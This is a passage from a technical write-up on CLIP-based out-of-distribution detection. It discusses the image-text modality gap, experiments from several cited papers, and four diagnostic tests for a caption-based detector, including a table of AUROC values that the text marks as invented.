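The improvement is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of the modality gap alone. MCM never learns from the test images, while the corrected detector adapts to them, and the full version also learns from the OOD images it has to detect. AdaNeg is a fairer comparison for the full version, which outperforms it by about 6 points. To isolate the gap's effect, one could learn the prototypes from a separate set of ID images and then freeze them.

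Adapting the prototypes can also make detection worse. If CLIP classifies the first alpaca images as horses with high confidence, the horse prototype moves towards alpacas, and later alpacas become harder to reject. On Places, the version that uses only class names had a lower AUROC than MCM, 88.61% against 90.31%.

Closing the gap does not by itself improve matching. In *UOT-GAP*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the gap as the distance between the average image vector and the average caption vector, using 1,000 photographs with captions. The gap was 0.825, and the correct match came first in 55.9% of searches between captions and photographs. Subtracting the average difference cut the gap to 0.009, but the success rate fell to 35.6%. Rotating one set of vectors to fit the other also nearly closed the gap but raised the rate to 82.9%, although the rotation was fitted to the same 1,000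 pairs, so some of the gain may be overfitting. Matching depends on whether each text is near the right images, which the size of the gap doesn't show.

### Does comparing text with text avoid the gap?

A caption and a class name are both text, so comparing them avoids the offset between image vectors and text vectors. But the score then depends on how well CLIP's text encoder works for comparing texts with each other, which it was not directly trained to do.

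*Cross the Gap* tested this by using CLIP to find the other captions of a photograph from one of its captions, which gave a mean average precision of 37.7. The researchers then replaced the query caption with an artificial input to the image encoder, adjusted until its vector resembled the caption's. This raised the score to 40.6, although the substitute contained no new information. Comparing text with text therefore works, but not quite as well as comparing images with text, which is what CLIP learned to do.

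Another of their experiments is closer to caption agreement. They replaced each image with an invented word, chosen so that the text vector of "a photo of" followed by that word was as close as possible to the image's vector. They then compared this phrase with the class names. Average accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 61.9% with the image itself to 56.4% with the phrase. Some of the drop could come from reducing an image to one word, but the same phrases had improved searches for similar images, so they can't have lost much information. The experiment measures classification, and OOD detection might suffer more or less.

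*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* disputes the theory behind these results. A single cosine leaves a vector's direction largely undetermined, but simple algebra can recover an image's whole vector from its cosines with 512 independent texts, and therefore its similarity to every other image. The same method recovers a text's vector from its cosines with images. However, the algebra shows only that these similarities are fixed, and their values could still be unhelpful.

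The paper's other explanation is that similarity depends on too many things at once. Two photographs of cats may differ in pose, background and style, and CLIP's vectors encode all of these differences. Captions can also differ in such details, as when one mentions the fence and another the weather. The paper proposes keeping only the directions in which CLIP's vectors for the ImageNet class names differ most from one another. This raised the average score for finding similar images from 41.6 to 49.0, but it made searches by weather or time of day worse, as one would expect if it removes information about the background.

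Caption agreement could apply the same technique to both of its vectors, giving less weight to the fence and more to the animal. This would need testing, since the paper applied the technique only to images. The directions should also come from a broad list of names, because three names such as "cat", "dog" and "horse" span too few directions to show how an alpaca differs from a horse.

So comparing text with text mostly moves the problem from the image-text comparison to the text-text one. The chosen-class score still has the original problem too, because CLIP picks the nearest class by comparing the image with the class names.

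### Finding the faulty part

Four tests can help explain why a caption-based detector performs badly. They need some labelled ID images and a collection of OOD images with the known classes removed. Each test should change only the part being tested.

1. **Paraphrase the class names.** Run the detector with several wordings, including fuller ones such as "Boeing 737-300, a passenger aircraft". If the AUROC varies widely, the class names are at fault, and the results for each class will show which ones. If no wording helps, the cause is elsewhere.
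2. **Shuffle the captions.** This is the control suggested above for T-QPM, in which each image gets another caption from its own dataset. A stable AUROC means that the captions only tell the datasets apart, and a sharp drop means that they contribute information about individual images.
3. **Substitute human captions.** Ask people who haven't seen the class list to describe the ID and OOD images, following the captioner's instructions. A clear improvement means that the captioner is at fault. No improvement suggests that the class names or the text encoder are holding the detector back.
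4. **Compare with an image-only score.** The distance to the nearest ID images is a good choice because it uses no text. If it works well while the caption score fails, the images are distinguishable and the text pathway is losing the difference. If both fail, the OOD images may simply be hard. MCM is a useful extra comparison, but it depends on the same class names and text encoder, so it can fail along with the captions.

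In the second test, an overall statistic can show no sign of the damage. When Yang and colleagues shuffled their captions, the modality gap stayed at exactly 0.825 because the set of captions was the same. But the share of searches that returned the right match in first place fell from 55.9% to 0.3%.

For the same reason, shuffling works only with the chosen-class score. The maximum version doesn't use the image, so shuffling captions within a dataset leaves its AUROC unchanged even if every caption was accurate. A combined score that includes the maximum, such as T-QPM's, partly shares this limit. With only three classes, some shuffled captions will name the right animal by chance, so the AUROC may not fall to 50%.

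The invented AUROCs below show what four different faults might look like, using the chosen-class score.

| Test | Poor captioner | Weak class names | Weak text encoder | Captions differ in style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector as built | 62 | 62 | 62 | 85 |
| Class names reworded | 60–63 | 55–78 | 59–64 | 83–86 |
| Captions shuffled | 54 | 55 | 54 | 84 |
| Human captions | 84 | 64 | 64 | 66 |
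| Distance to nearest ID images | 82 | 82 | 82 | 64 |

In the third column, neither new names nor better captions help, although the images are easy to tell apart. The next step would be to keep the same captions but replace the cosine similarity with a language model's judgement. If the AUROC then rises, the captions contained the necessary information and CLIP's text encoder was losing it.

Rewording and shuffling take almost no time, so they should come first. Human captions take longer to collect, and a small sample may be inconclusive. With 100 ID and 100 OOD images, an AUROC of 70% is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, so a gain of two or three points from human captions would not be enough to show that the captioner is the problem.
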